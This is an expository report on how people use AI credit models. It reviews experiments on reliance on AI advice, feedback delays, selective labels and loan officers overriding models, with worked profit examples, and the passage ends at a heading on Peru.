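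In recent experiments with generative AI, people adjusted to its errors without abandoning it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool after seeing it make one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce bids more than errors on hard ones.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the experiment comparing the two kinds of adviser, people accepted the AI's position 83% of the time and the human's 65%.

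Their experiments also show that people can learn from feedback which AI to follow when the differences are large. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an AI with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without the answers, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, so they didn't learn which AI to avoid. These questions have definite answers, and one mistake is enough to show that an adviser isn't perfect, whereas a lender's staff have to distinguish a good forecast from a slightly worse one.

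### Beliefs about the model and confidence in oneself

An officer's decisions could swing from one loan to the next while her opinion of the model changed slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 participants directly how accurate they thought a simulated AI was. Participants used the same AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. As they saw it succeed or fail, their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied.

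Suppose an officer thinks a model is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get 7 of 10 cases right. She then sees it get 9 of the next 10 right. Under Bayes' rule, she should raise her estimate to 16 out of 20, or 80%. If she moved her estimate only half as far, she would end at 75%.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though the accuracy had changed. If loan officers behave the same way, they may judge a good new model partly by the record of the poor one it replaced.

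Feedback also affects how people judge themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, in three rounds of 40 cases. Participants worked alone in the first and last rounds and saw an AI's predictions in the middle one. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Without it, participants were right about 64% of the time.

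Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's level during the middle round, but their accuracy did not improve. The change persisted in the last round among those who never learned whether they were right. It was smaller among those who received feedback after each case, and by the last round their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. No group worked without the AI, so growing familiarity with the task could explain some of the change. Still, feedback seems to have limited the overconfidence that came from working with a confident model. Such overconfidence is harmful because an officer who is right 64% of the time but feels 80% sure will overrule the model too readily.

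### How much one default can reveal

A default after an 80% forecast of repayment should lower a loan officer's confidence in the model only slightly, because one in five such borrowers will default even if the forecast is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the model's 80% forecasts are correct and a 10% chance that the true repayment rate is 70%, which gives odds of 9:1 in the model's favour. A default has a probability of 20% if the model is correct and 30% if it isn't, so the odds fall to 9 × 20/30, or 6:1. Her confidence in the forecasts should therefore drop from 90% to about 86%, which gives her little reason to handle the next application differently.

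Twenty outcomes don't settle the question either. If the true repayment rate is 80%, the standard error of the share who repay among n borrowers is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

For 20 borrowers, the standard error is about 0.09, or 9 percentage points, so it would not be unusual for 14 or 18 of them to repay. For a 10-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 5 points, which requires 0.16 / 0.05², or 64 loans, all with forecasts near 80%.

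With 64 loans, the chance of detecting the problem is still only about 50%. If the true rate is 70%, the observed share will be above 70% about half the time, and the gap will then be smaller than two standard errors. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 140 loans. These figures assume that defaults are independent. In a recession many borrowers default together, so 140 loans from one bad year provide less information than the formula implies.

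An officer who approves 300 loans a year, 30 of them with forecasts near 80%, would need more than four years to approve 140 such loans. By then the lender may have replaced the model.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The experiments above mostly gave feedback within seconds. A lender that counts a loan as bad if it falls 90 days behind within two years may learn of a default after a few months, but it can't count a loan as good until the two years are over.

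This timing distorts what officers see. Suppose an officer approves 100 loans, each with a forecast 80% chance of repayment, and the forecasts are accurate. Twelve borrowers default in the first year and eight in the second. If the lender reports only settled cases, the officer will have heard of twelve defaults and no repayments by the end of the first year. An officer who reacts to bad outcomes as the speed-dating participants did would lose faith in an accurate model long before hearing of any repayments.

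Delay also makes it harder to work out which decision caused a result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval strategy game. Players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with a separate AI advising on each. They made a series of linked decisions over up to seven minutes and saw their score only at the end. Scores depended mainly on when players sent aircraft to defend, but after a bad game many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attacks. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and so the wrong adviser.

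The evidence is weak. The analysis covers 26 people, all of whom received delayed scores, so it can't establish that the delay caused the misplaced blame. But assigning blame correctly is at least as hard in lending. When a loan defaults after 14 months, the cause may be the forecast, the officer's reading of the application, the interest rate, or an unforeseeable job loss. The officer may not even remember whether she followed the forecast.

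### Outcomes that never arrive

Waiting longer doesn't show whether the applicants a lender turned away would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply, a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default loses 5,000, so the decision threshold is again 83%. The officer follows the model and approves 600. The 400 she denies include 100 seasonal workers, whose repayment probability the model badly underestimates.

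| Applicants | Number | Model's forecast | Would repay | Would default | What the lender observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 90% | 540 | 60 | 540 repayments, 60 defaults |
| Denied, forecast correct | 300 | 65% | 195 | 105 | Nothing |
| Denied, seasonal workers | 100 | 70% | 92 | 8 | Nothing |

Lending to the seasonal workers would have earned 92,000 and lost 40,000, a profit of 52,000. That is more than a fifth of the 240,000 that the lender earns on its approved loans. But the lender has no record showing that denying them was a mistake. The officer remembers 60 defaults and never learns whether the denied applicants would have repaid. Checking the model against repayments doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the model predicted that 90% of the approved borrowers would repay, and 90% did.

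An officer who learns from the outcomes she sees will tend to become too strict. Suppose she responds to the 60 defaults by denying the 100 weakest applicants in the approved group, of whom 85 would have repaid. The default rate among her loans falls from 10% to 9%, which looks like progress, but the lender's profit falls by 10,000.

The model's next training data have the same gap. They include outcomes for 600 borrowers but none for the seasonal workers, so they provide no evidence against the 70% forecast. A lender using the new model will probably deny such workers again, and the following year's data will leave them out too.

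*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted applicants can lead a model as far from the right answer as its design allows. In the paper's example, there are two groups, and everyone in both would repay. A model trained on all applicants would treat the groups alike. But if the first model accepts only the smaller group, which makes up a tenth of applicants, the next model is trained only on that group's repayments, and training pushes it to favour the group as strongly as possible. The example uses a very simple model with one adjustable weight, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

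### Ways to learn more from outcomes

The simplest way to keep loan officers from overreacting to single outcomes is to report many at once. A lender could tell an officer that 158 of her last 200 borrowers with repayment forecasts near 80% had repaid. That is 79%, with a standard error of about 3 points, so she could see that defaults were about as common as forecast. The summary should cover only loans old enough to have a final outcome, or early defaults will dominate it. It could also separate the loans on which the officer followed the model from those on which she overrode it. None of the experiments in this section tested this proposal by comparing such summaries with outcomes shown one by one.

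Practice on old loans would remove the delay. Officers could judge past applications, see the model's forecasts and learn the outcomes immediately, as participants do in experiments. The results of Jones and colleagues and of Li and colleagues suggest that prompt feedback can help people recognise a bad adviser and avoid overconfidence. Neither group tested lenders' staff or checked whether the benefit lasted for months. The old loans would also include only applications the lender had approved, so practice could not correct a mistaken view of the people it denies.

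To learn about those people, a lender has to approve some of them. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) presents a method for doing this while keeping the expected share of defaults among approved loans below a cap that the lender chooses. The method separates the types of applicant the lender has observed often enough from those it knows too little about. A model decides on applicants in the first group, and the lender approves some in the second to see whether they repay.

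Keswani and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets, one on income and one on German credit, and hid the outcomes of people the method rejected. Over repeated rounds, it approved more of the deserving applicants in every group, though its overall performance was slightly lower. No lender took part in the test, and the guarantee on defaults assumes that the lender's original rule already meets the cap.

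In the example above, the cost of learning whether denied applicants would repay depends on whom the lender approves. Approving 50 of the 400 denied applicants at random would lose about 35,000 on average and would include only 12 or 13 seasonal workers, too few to show with any confidence that a 70% forecast is wrong. Approving 50 seasonal workers would produce about 46 repayments, far more than the 35 the model predicts, and would earn 26,000. But the lender can't know that in advance, and the model's forecast implies a loss of 40,000 on those loans, so the lender won't pay to test the forecast unless someone suspects it is wrong. Borrowers also bear some of the risk, since those who default end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

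Valdrighi and colleagues offer an alternative that requires no extra loans. The lender states a range for each denied applicant's repayment probability, such as 50% to 95%. During training, the method penalises the model at least as heavily as the worst case in that range would. This keeps the model from making confident predictions about people whose outcomes nobody observed. They prove a limit on how far each retraining step can be from the result with complete data, and this limit shrinks as the ranges narrow or the lender denies fewer people.

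In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. Its guarantee holds only if the ranges contain the true values. For example, a lender that was wrongly sure no seasonal worker had more than an 80% chance of repaying would build its old mistake into the new model.

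## A microloan company: when evaluators overrule the model

In most of the loan experiments described so far, people who saw a model's output made less accurate decisions than the model would have made alone. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, report a better result from a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The gain came from a few cases in which evaluators overruled a wrong recommendation. Evaluators were best at spotting these errors when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other.

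Lu and Zhang ran a companion experiment at a large Asian microloan company. People there improved on the algorithm only when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation of the algorithm's recommendation.

### What the evaluators saw

Evaluators first decided on each application on their own, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. Descriptions of the study don't mention a repayment probability, so evaluators probably couldn't tell whether a recommendation was clear-cut or borderline.

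The experiment had four conditions: evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw or didn't see the algorithm's rationale, meaning the main factors behind its recommendation. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Lu, introduces the study as one that encouraged loan officers to question the AI. But Lu describes a milder treatment, in which the researchers only varied whether officers could see those factors.

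Wang and colleagues measure success by "decision augmentation", which counts both correct approvals and correct denials. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, written by the editors of the journal issue that carried the study, reports that people and the algorithm together did better on this measure than either alone in all four conditions. According to an abstract of the study on *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's page about this research, showing the rationale reduced the benefit of collaboration when information was limited and increased it when information was rich.

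The abstracts and Lu's interview give the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of evaluators, so they don't show how much a lender would gain. The measure also requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which a lender's ordinary records don't show because of selective labels. A lender can avoid this problem by funding every application in a trial, or by asking evaluators to judge old loans. Either way, evaluators who knew their decisions didn't affect the loan might overrule the algorithm more boldly than they would at work.

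### Why a few overrides helped and many did not

Lu told Arizona State University that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. Evaluators made their results worse when they disagreed with it too often.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an algorithm approves 700 of 1,000 applications and rejects the other 300. Of the approved applicants, 40 default, and 60 of those rejected would have repaid, so the algorithm is right 900 times. Evaluators then approve some of the applicants it rejected. As before, a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default loses 5,000.

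| Rejections overruled | Would repay | Would default | Change in correct decisions | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 3 | +24 | +12,000 |
| 90 | 54 | 36 | +18 | −126,000 |
| 150 | 60 | 90 | −30 | −390,000 |

As evaluators overrule more rejections, they run out of good applicants to approve and approve more bad ones. In the last row, they have approved every applicant the algorithm wrongly rejected, but they still do worse than if they had never overruled it. Wang and colleagues likewise found that disagreement had a nonlinear effect on the benefit of collaboration.

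The table also separates two errors, which Lu calls Type I (approving someone who defaults) and Type II (rejecting someone who would have repaid). In the interview, Lu reports that collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. The first row fits this pattern, since wrongful rejections fell from 60 to 33 while defaults rose from 40 to 43.

Lu regards the drop in wrongful rejections as a gain in fairness, since a wrongful rejection harms a person who would have repaid. Whether the lender also gains depends on how much it loses on a default compared with what it earns on a repaid loan. In the second row, accuracy improves but the lender loses money, because only 60% of the newly approved borrowers repay, well below the decision threshold of 83%. A rise in defaults could therefore cancel the profit from applicants who are no longer wrongly rejected,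 even if the rise is too small to be statistically significant.

### What a contradiction tells an evaluator

Lu attributes the useful overrides to "algorithm self-contradiction," in which the factors highlighted by the algorithm seemed inconsistent. In these cases, evaluators were more likely to disagree with the recommendation, and their disagreement was more likely to improve the decision. Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to more disagreement but did not increase the benefit of collaboration.

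Suppose a market trader applies for a small loan and the algorithm recommends rejecting her. The two main reasons it gives are that her income is low and that she spends large sums online every month. Each could be a sign of risk, but she couldn't keep up that spending on that income alone, so she either earns more than the form shows or is borrowing elsewhere.

Suppose half the applicants with this combination have understated their income, and 92% of those repay. The other half have hidden debts, and 48% of those repay. The algorithm can't distinguish the two groups, so it gives everyone a 70% chance of repaying, which is correct on average. That is below the threshold, and approving all of them would lose an average of 800 per loan.

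The contradiction alone therefore doesn't justify approving the trader, but it gives the evaluator a specific question to investigate. If the file shows that the online purchases are wholesale stock for her stall, she belongs to the 92% group and the loan has an expected profit of 520. If it shows payments to other lenders, the rejection stands. If the file always contained the answer, checking it would earn the lender an average of 260 per applicant, before the cost of the evaluator's time.

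This could explain why the rationale had opposite effects in the two information conditions. An evaluator with rich information can find out what lies behind a contradiction, while one with limited information can notice it but has to guess the cause, and may then overrule a sound recommendation and make a bad decision. Wang and colleagues' results fit this account, though the experiment didn't test it directly.

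Loan officers in another study used surprising facts in a similar way. Liu (2022) found in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* that they treated prominent numbers in an application as red flags showing where to gather more "soft" information, which is hard to quantify.

Showing a probability would not necessarily tell the evaluator which files need a closer look. A second applicant whose income, debts and payment history are all slightly weak might also get 70%. Nothing in that file needs explaining, and a closer look is unlikely to change the decision. The two applicants have the same probability, but only the trader's rationale gives the evaluator something to check. Mixed evidence is also different from a contradiction. One person can have both a good payment history and high debt, and the algorithm is good at weighing them against each other.

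### The companion experiment on information and explanations

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested how information and explanations affected defaults. They expected evaluators to think more deliberately when given more information, because the task would be more demanding, and when given the algorithm's explanation, because it would provide an example of good reasoning.

W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), an article from Lu's university, describes what evaluators saw. The smaller set had 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history at other microlenders. The larger set added about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant visited places such as malls and hospitals. The article gives these default rates:

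| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | Large set | 10.6% |
| AI alone | Large set | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI and its explanations | Large set | 3.1% |

The default rate was 7.5 percentage points lower when evaluators had the AI, its explanations and the large set of information than when they worked alone. The AI alone would have lowered the rate by 5.4 points, so the evaluators contributed the other 2.1. They did not significantly improve on the AI's performance when they had only the large set of information or only the explanations.

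A lower default rate can come from approving fewer people, as with the officer who became too strict in the earlier example. With the stakes used above, 1,000 loans with a 5.2% default rate earn 688,000. At 3.1%, about 845 loans earn the same amount. If the evaluators approved about 15% fewer applicants than the AI, the lender would have earned no more by involving them. Without the approval rates, we can't tell from the drop in defaults whether the evaluators made lending more profitable.

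The choice of measure also helps explain why the two studies differ. Wang and colleagues found a benefit from collaboration in every condition, while Lu and Zhang found one only when evaluators had both rich information and explanations. An evaluator who approves good applicants whom the model would reject may not lower the default rate. In the first row of the earlier table, decisions improve, yet the default rate among approved loans rises from 5.7% to 5.9%. A study that measured only defaults would miss that benefit.

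### Rethinking and gender

The AI relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness, which introduced a gender bias because men are more likely to play. According to Lu and Zhang, evaluators who had both the large set of information and the explanations rethought the recommendations, which narrowed the gender gap and made predictions more accurate. These evaluators connected new kinds of data, such as gaming, with other easily overlooked facts that could correct the AI's mistakes. For example, an evaluator might see that gaming had driven a recommendation and then check whether the applicant's income and payment history supported it.

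The gap could also have narrowed because evaluators simply preferred women. In an earlier study of microlending, which *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* also summarises, Lu and other colleagues found that human evaluators favoured women, partly because of their beliefs about borrowers and partly out of preference. If the AI's use of gaming favoured men, that preference would have narrowed the gap without any rethinking. The lower default rate is evidence against this explanation, since removing either kind of bias raised profits in the earlier study's simulations, but it doesn't rule the explanation out.

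Later experiments by Lu and colleagues in microlending give mixed support to the idea that deeper thought leads to better decisions. Asking evaluators to take the borrower's perspective and consider the borrower's circumstances made them deliberate more and improved accuracy. Telling evaluators that they were the main authority made them process information more deeply and use the AI's advice more selectively, but Lu and colleagues report only that the evaluators' decisions got no worse.

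Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and asking people to reconsider cases whose features don't form a consistent pattern. The German banks described earlier instead send applicants with a yellow light to an analyst. If Lu and Zhang are right, some of those files contain nothing an analyst can resolve, while some applications with a clear red light would benefit from a second look.

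### Why explanations helped here and not in most laboratory tasks

In the laboratory loan tasks, explanations mostly made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Lu says that in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the rationale barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the model but made their overrides more selective. Lu doesn't limit this remark to the rich-information condition, though that is where the abstract reports a benefit.

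The evaluators' experience is one possible reason. They assessed loans for a living, and someone who has never done so may not notice when two facts about a borrower conflict. But experience isn't enough by itself, because Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists were also experienced and still did worse than the model. Those specialists saw no explanations, so we can't tell whether explanations would have helped them.

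Real stakes may also have made evaluators more careful than laboratory participants, most of whom earned only a few cents for a correct decision. But actual lending is not essential for people and an AI to outperform either alone, since Luong, Kumar and Lang (2020) found that they could do so under the right conditions in a paid experiment with past loan data. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, estimates that workers with an algorithm's support probably made better and fairer decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. Those workers had both experience and real responsibility, so the result can't separate the effects of the two.

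The amount of information can explain why the same kind of rationale helped when information was rich and hurt when it was limited. Neither experience nor stakes can explain this alone. Participants in Jakubik and colleagues' laboratory task had only six facts about each borrower, so if an explanation had made a participant suspicious, there would have been almost nothing else to check.

The evaluators may also have known something that the model didn't. In the companion experiment, the AI used the large data set too, so the evaluators didn't simply have more data. More likely, they understood what the data meant, for example, why a trader with a low stated income might buy so much online. In other settings, people do have facts that the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, find that loan officers add more to profits when decisions draw on more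 soft information.

An explanation can help people use their private information by showing them what the model has already considered. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weights, whether or not they had useful private information. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something valuable and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this error.

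Rich information helps only while it distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. In another experiment described on Lu's page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share that applicants had written with a language model's help. When that share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, with no change in defaults. At 60–75%, the applications were so similar in style that evaluators put in less effort and grew more cautious, and the resulting loans performed worse.

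## A small-business lender: what loan officers add to the model's recommendation

At a lender in Zhejiang, in eastern China, loan officers speak to each applicant before deciding, so they can learn things the model has no record of. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment could not speak to applicants. Chen and colleagues estimate that in 2024 the officers' decisions earned slightly more on average than the model's recommendations would have. That estimate depends on assumptions about loans the lender never made. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different assumption, the estimated average difference was negative.

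### From the model's report to the officer's decision

The company lends to small-business owners, who typically ask for several hundred thousand yuan. Loan officers decided on applications until 2020, and from 2021 a model decided alone. Because regulators capped interest rates, the company couldn't charge risky borrowers enough to cover their expected defaults, and the model rejected so many applicants that the rejections limited the company's growth. In mid-2023 the company hired new loan officers to make the final decisions because it wanted to lend more. The change therefore doesn't imply that the model had predicted badly.

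An applicant first deals with a customer officer, who brings in business and collects the documents. The model then analyses them along with more than 20,000 variables, including credit registry records, purchased data and the applicant's past borrowing from the company. It produces a report that recommends approval or denial and, in either case, proposes a credit limit, an interest rate and a term.

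The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who reads the report and holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer. The loan officer then makes the final decision and sets the terms. Borrowers draw on the approved credit when they need it, about four times on average.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers' terms were much more generous than the model's:

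| Average terms | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

For 60.9% of these loans, the model had recommended denial. In the microloan experiment, by contrast, the gains came from a few well-aimed overrides.

### Measuring an officer's contribution

Chen and colleagues compare the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the model's terms:

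contribution = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the model's terms) / amount borrowed

Actual profit is the present value of the borrower's payments, plus anything recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- The borrower would have drawn the same share of the model's credit limit as of the officer's.
- The borrower would have repaid the same share of the principal on the same dates, and so would have defaulted in the same cases.
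- The borrower would have paid the model's interest rate. If the model recommended denial, the estimate instead uses the average rate on loans approved the month before.

Suppose the model recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 16%, and the officer grants 200,000 at 14%. The shop owner borrows 100,000 for a year, which is half of the officer's limit, so the method assumes she would have borrowed half of the model's limit, or 50,000, on the model's terms. The figures in the table are not discounted.

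| What the shop owner does | Actual profit | Estimated profit on the model's terms | Officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays everything with interest | 14,000 | 8,000 | +6% |
| Repays 60,000 and no interest | −40,000 | −20,000 | −20% |

An officer who raises the limit therefore scores well if the borrower repays and badly if the borrower defaults. In the paper's example, an officer doubled the limit and cut the rate by two points. The borrower repaid most of the money within about six months, and the officer's contribution was 2.44%.

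### How firm the average is

The officers' average contribution was +0.209%, or 209 yuan per 100,000 borrowed, and their contribution was positive for 57% of loans. It varied widely from loan to loan, with a standard deviation of about 6.2 percentage points. Officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the model's terms. These figures don't deduct the officers' pay.

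In the December 2025 version of the paper, the average contribution was −0.495%. The actual profits were the same as in the later version, but the estimated profit on the model's terms was 13,377 yuan. For that estimate, Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers the model recommended denying would have paid its recommended rates, which were often very high. In the later version, they used the previous month's average rate instead, reasoning that a lender that denied these applicants would have lent the money to others. This is more realistic, but the average is weak evidence that officers add value because changing this one assumption changes its sign.

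The calculation also depends on the assumption about borrowing. If the shop owner needed 100,000 yuan regardless of her limit, she would have borrowed all of it on the model's terms and paid 16,000 in interest. The officer's contribution would then be −2% instead of +6%. Chen and colleagues consider this alternative assumption unreasonable because people tend to borrow more when their limit is higher. When they used it, their findings about what raises or lowers officers' contributions became much weaker.

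In conference slides on Chen and colleagues' paper, Miao Liu, whose study of loan officers was discussed in the previous section, called the assumption about defaults the most troubling. A larger loan may itself cause a default. If the shop owner who failed to repay 100,000 could have repaid 50,000, the model's terms would have earned 8,000, and the officer's contribution would be −48%, not −20%. If the model had recommended denying her, the method would still assign the model a loss of 20,000, even though denying the loan would have avoided that loss. About 16% of the loans in the sample defaulted, which the company defines as a payment at least ten days late, so the problem could affect many loans.

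The sample also leaves out every applicant an officer rejected, because no one can observe whether they would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. The measured contribution therefore wouldn't fall if an officer lost the company money by turning away good borrowers the model had approved, or rise if the officer turned away bad ones. Liu suggests counting the applicants whom the model approved and officers rejected. If they are under 5% of applications, their absence is a small concern, but at 20–30% the findings would need much stronger caveats.

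Some checks would not rely on hypothetical loans. Liu proposes comparing what borrowers actually did, such as how late they paid, and estimating how the chance of late payment changes with a loan's size, rate and length. A lender could also check whether the loans its model recommended denying made money. According to the December version, they earned less than the loans that both the model and the officer approved, but they may still have made money.

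### Information, incentives and fatigue

Chen and colleagues also tested which loans had higher or lower contributions, using officers' comments justifying their decisions and records of who approved each loan and when. The table shows the difference in contribution between loans with each feature and loans without it, after allowing for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer. All the differences are statistically significant.

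| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Information from outside the model** | | |
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Comment mentions the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
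| **Personal ties and targets** | | |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Customer officer works in a remote region | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| **Distrust of the model and fatigue** | | |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
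| Approval came just before or after a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Approval came in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |

The comments show what officers can learn from a conversation. One officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another found that a borrower with a pending court case was the plaintiff. A model given only the existence of a lawsuit may count it against the borrower, but an officer who knows which side the borrower is on can correct the estimate.

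When loan officers ask again for bank statements or a business licence, the model has already used those documents, so adjusting its estimate for them would count the same information twice. Loan officers contributed less on these loans, which is consistent with this explanation, but the difference shrank to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant when Chen and colleagues tested all the features together.

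The positive figures for comments have another possible explanation. An officer who wants to grant a much larger limit than the model proposed may write more to justify it. Under the method, a larger limit raises the contribution whenever the borrower repays. Long comments could therefore accompany high contributions even if the information in them didn't help the officer choose. Liu adds that officers may approve some applicants only because they heard something favourable, and that the missing rejections probably make this information look more valuable than it is.

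The figures for ties and targets are larger, but they may not reflect bad loans. Chen and colleagues expected officers to be lenient with people from their own province, and to approve weaker applicants when they fell behind on their targets. But the differences hardly changed when they left out the loans that defaulted. On the remaining loans, an officer's measured contribution can be lower only because the officer lent less or charged less relative to the model's terms. Favouritism therefore seems to have cost the company money mainly through cheap loans.

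The largest figure, for loans from other lenders, is the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues treat these loans as a sign that the officer distrusts the model. They reason that a model should handle such complicated borrowers better than an officer, so officers who depart from its advice there are probably overrating themselves. But the feature describes the borrower, not the officer's attitude, and the December version used it to measure how complex an application was. All twelve features together explain only about 3% of the variation in contributions, so they would be little help in predicting which of an officer's decisions will be beneficial.

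### Rewarding quality as well as quantity

Officers received a salary and a bonus. Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating them, but the number of loans they approved mattered a great deal, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. From 1 July, the company gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on that officer's loans from the previous 12 months.

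Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year. The table lists the features whose difference in contribution changed significantly at the 5% level.

| Feature of the loan | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote region | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind the usual pace | −0.60 | −0.94 |
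| Borrower has other loans | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Personal ties seem to have hurt the company less under the new policy, and information about families helped more. But falling behind on approvals did more harm, perhaps because officers still had to approve many loans while also worrying about defaults. Chen and colleagues suggest that paying closer attention to quality also tired the officers, which would explain why the busiest hours became a problem only in the second half.

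All the officers came under the new policy at once, so the study had no comparison group. The officers also had six more months of experience in the second half of the year. Because the study left out loans that were still running, it included only 7,115 from the second half, compared with 11,375 from the first. The loans that had finished may not have been typical.

### Giving lenders more freedom to depart from a model

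An experiment can avoid the imagined loan by giving some lenders more discretion than others and tracking what happens. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports such an experiment with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network assigned each customer a credit score and a recommended credit limit. A randomly chosen half of the suppliers also got a slider, set at the recommended limit, that they could move up or down to reflect their own expertise and private information.

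The suppliers without the slider could also lend more or less than the network recommended, so the experiment compared more discretion with less among people who had the same model. After the slider was introduced, departures from the recommended limits grew 18% more among the suppliers who had it. They didn't lend more overall, but moved credit from some customers to others.

On average, customers of the suppliers with the slider later paid more reliably and had better credit scores. But the improvement came only from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts, apparently because the network already had enough data on them. The Chinese officers' comments also suggested that people help most where the model has the least information,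 but this evidence is stronger because the slider was assigned at random.

The slider also led to riskier lending when several suppliers were competing for the same customer. Those suppliers then received more orders, so they may have accepted the risk on purpose. A measure based only on credit risk would count that as a mistake. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The experiment's results may not carry over to ordinary loans, since a supplier earns money from the goods it sells as well as from the credit.

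### Underwriters against a machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in which people and an algorithm worked separately. A US company that finances car loans for borrowers with poor credit randomly sent each application either to a human underwriter or to an automated system that did the whole job. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

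These percentages are relative. Across about 141,000 loans, the algorithm's default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than people's, and the average was about 23%. Its interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

Part of the reason is that the underwriters worked with coarser information. They followed company guidelines to sort borrowers into a few risk tiers, and everyone in a tier got the same rate. The automated system put the same kinds of facts into a regression equation, so its rates could also reflect differences within a tier. Liu likewise found that a machine-learning model was substantially better than small-business loan officers at processing the coded information in their files.

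The underwriters' incentives also mattered. Car dealers offer each loan to several lenders and accept the best bid. According to an early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), the underwriters earned a monthly commission, which gave them a reason to bid low interest rates. The company restricted loans to risky borrowers that exceeded 125% of the car's value, and human-approved loans clustered at that limit, where an underwriter could follow the rules and still win business that was bad for the company.

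The experiment is strong evidence for automating this company's old process. But Jansen and colleagues compared human underwriting with full automation, so their result doesn't show how well underwriters would do if they saw the system's estimate and could override it. The Chinese lender's officers had a model's advice, and their incentives still seem to have affected their decisions. Better predictions may therefore solve the problem of complexity while commission continues to influence decisions.

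### Automatic approval and loans to women in Peru

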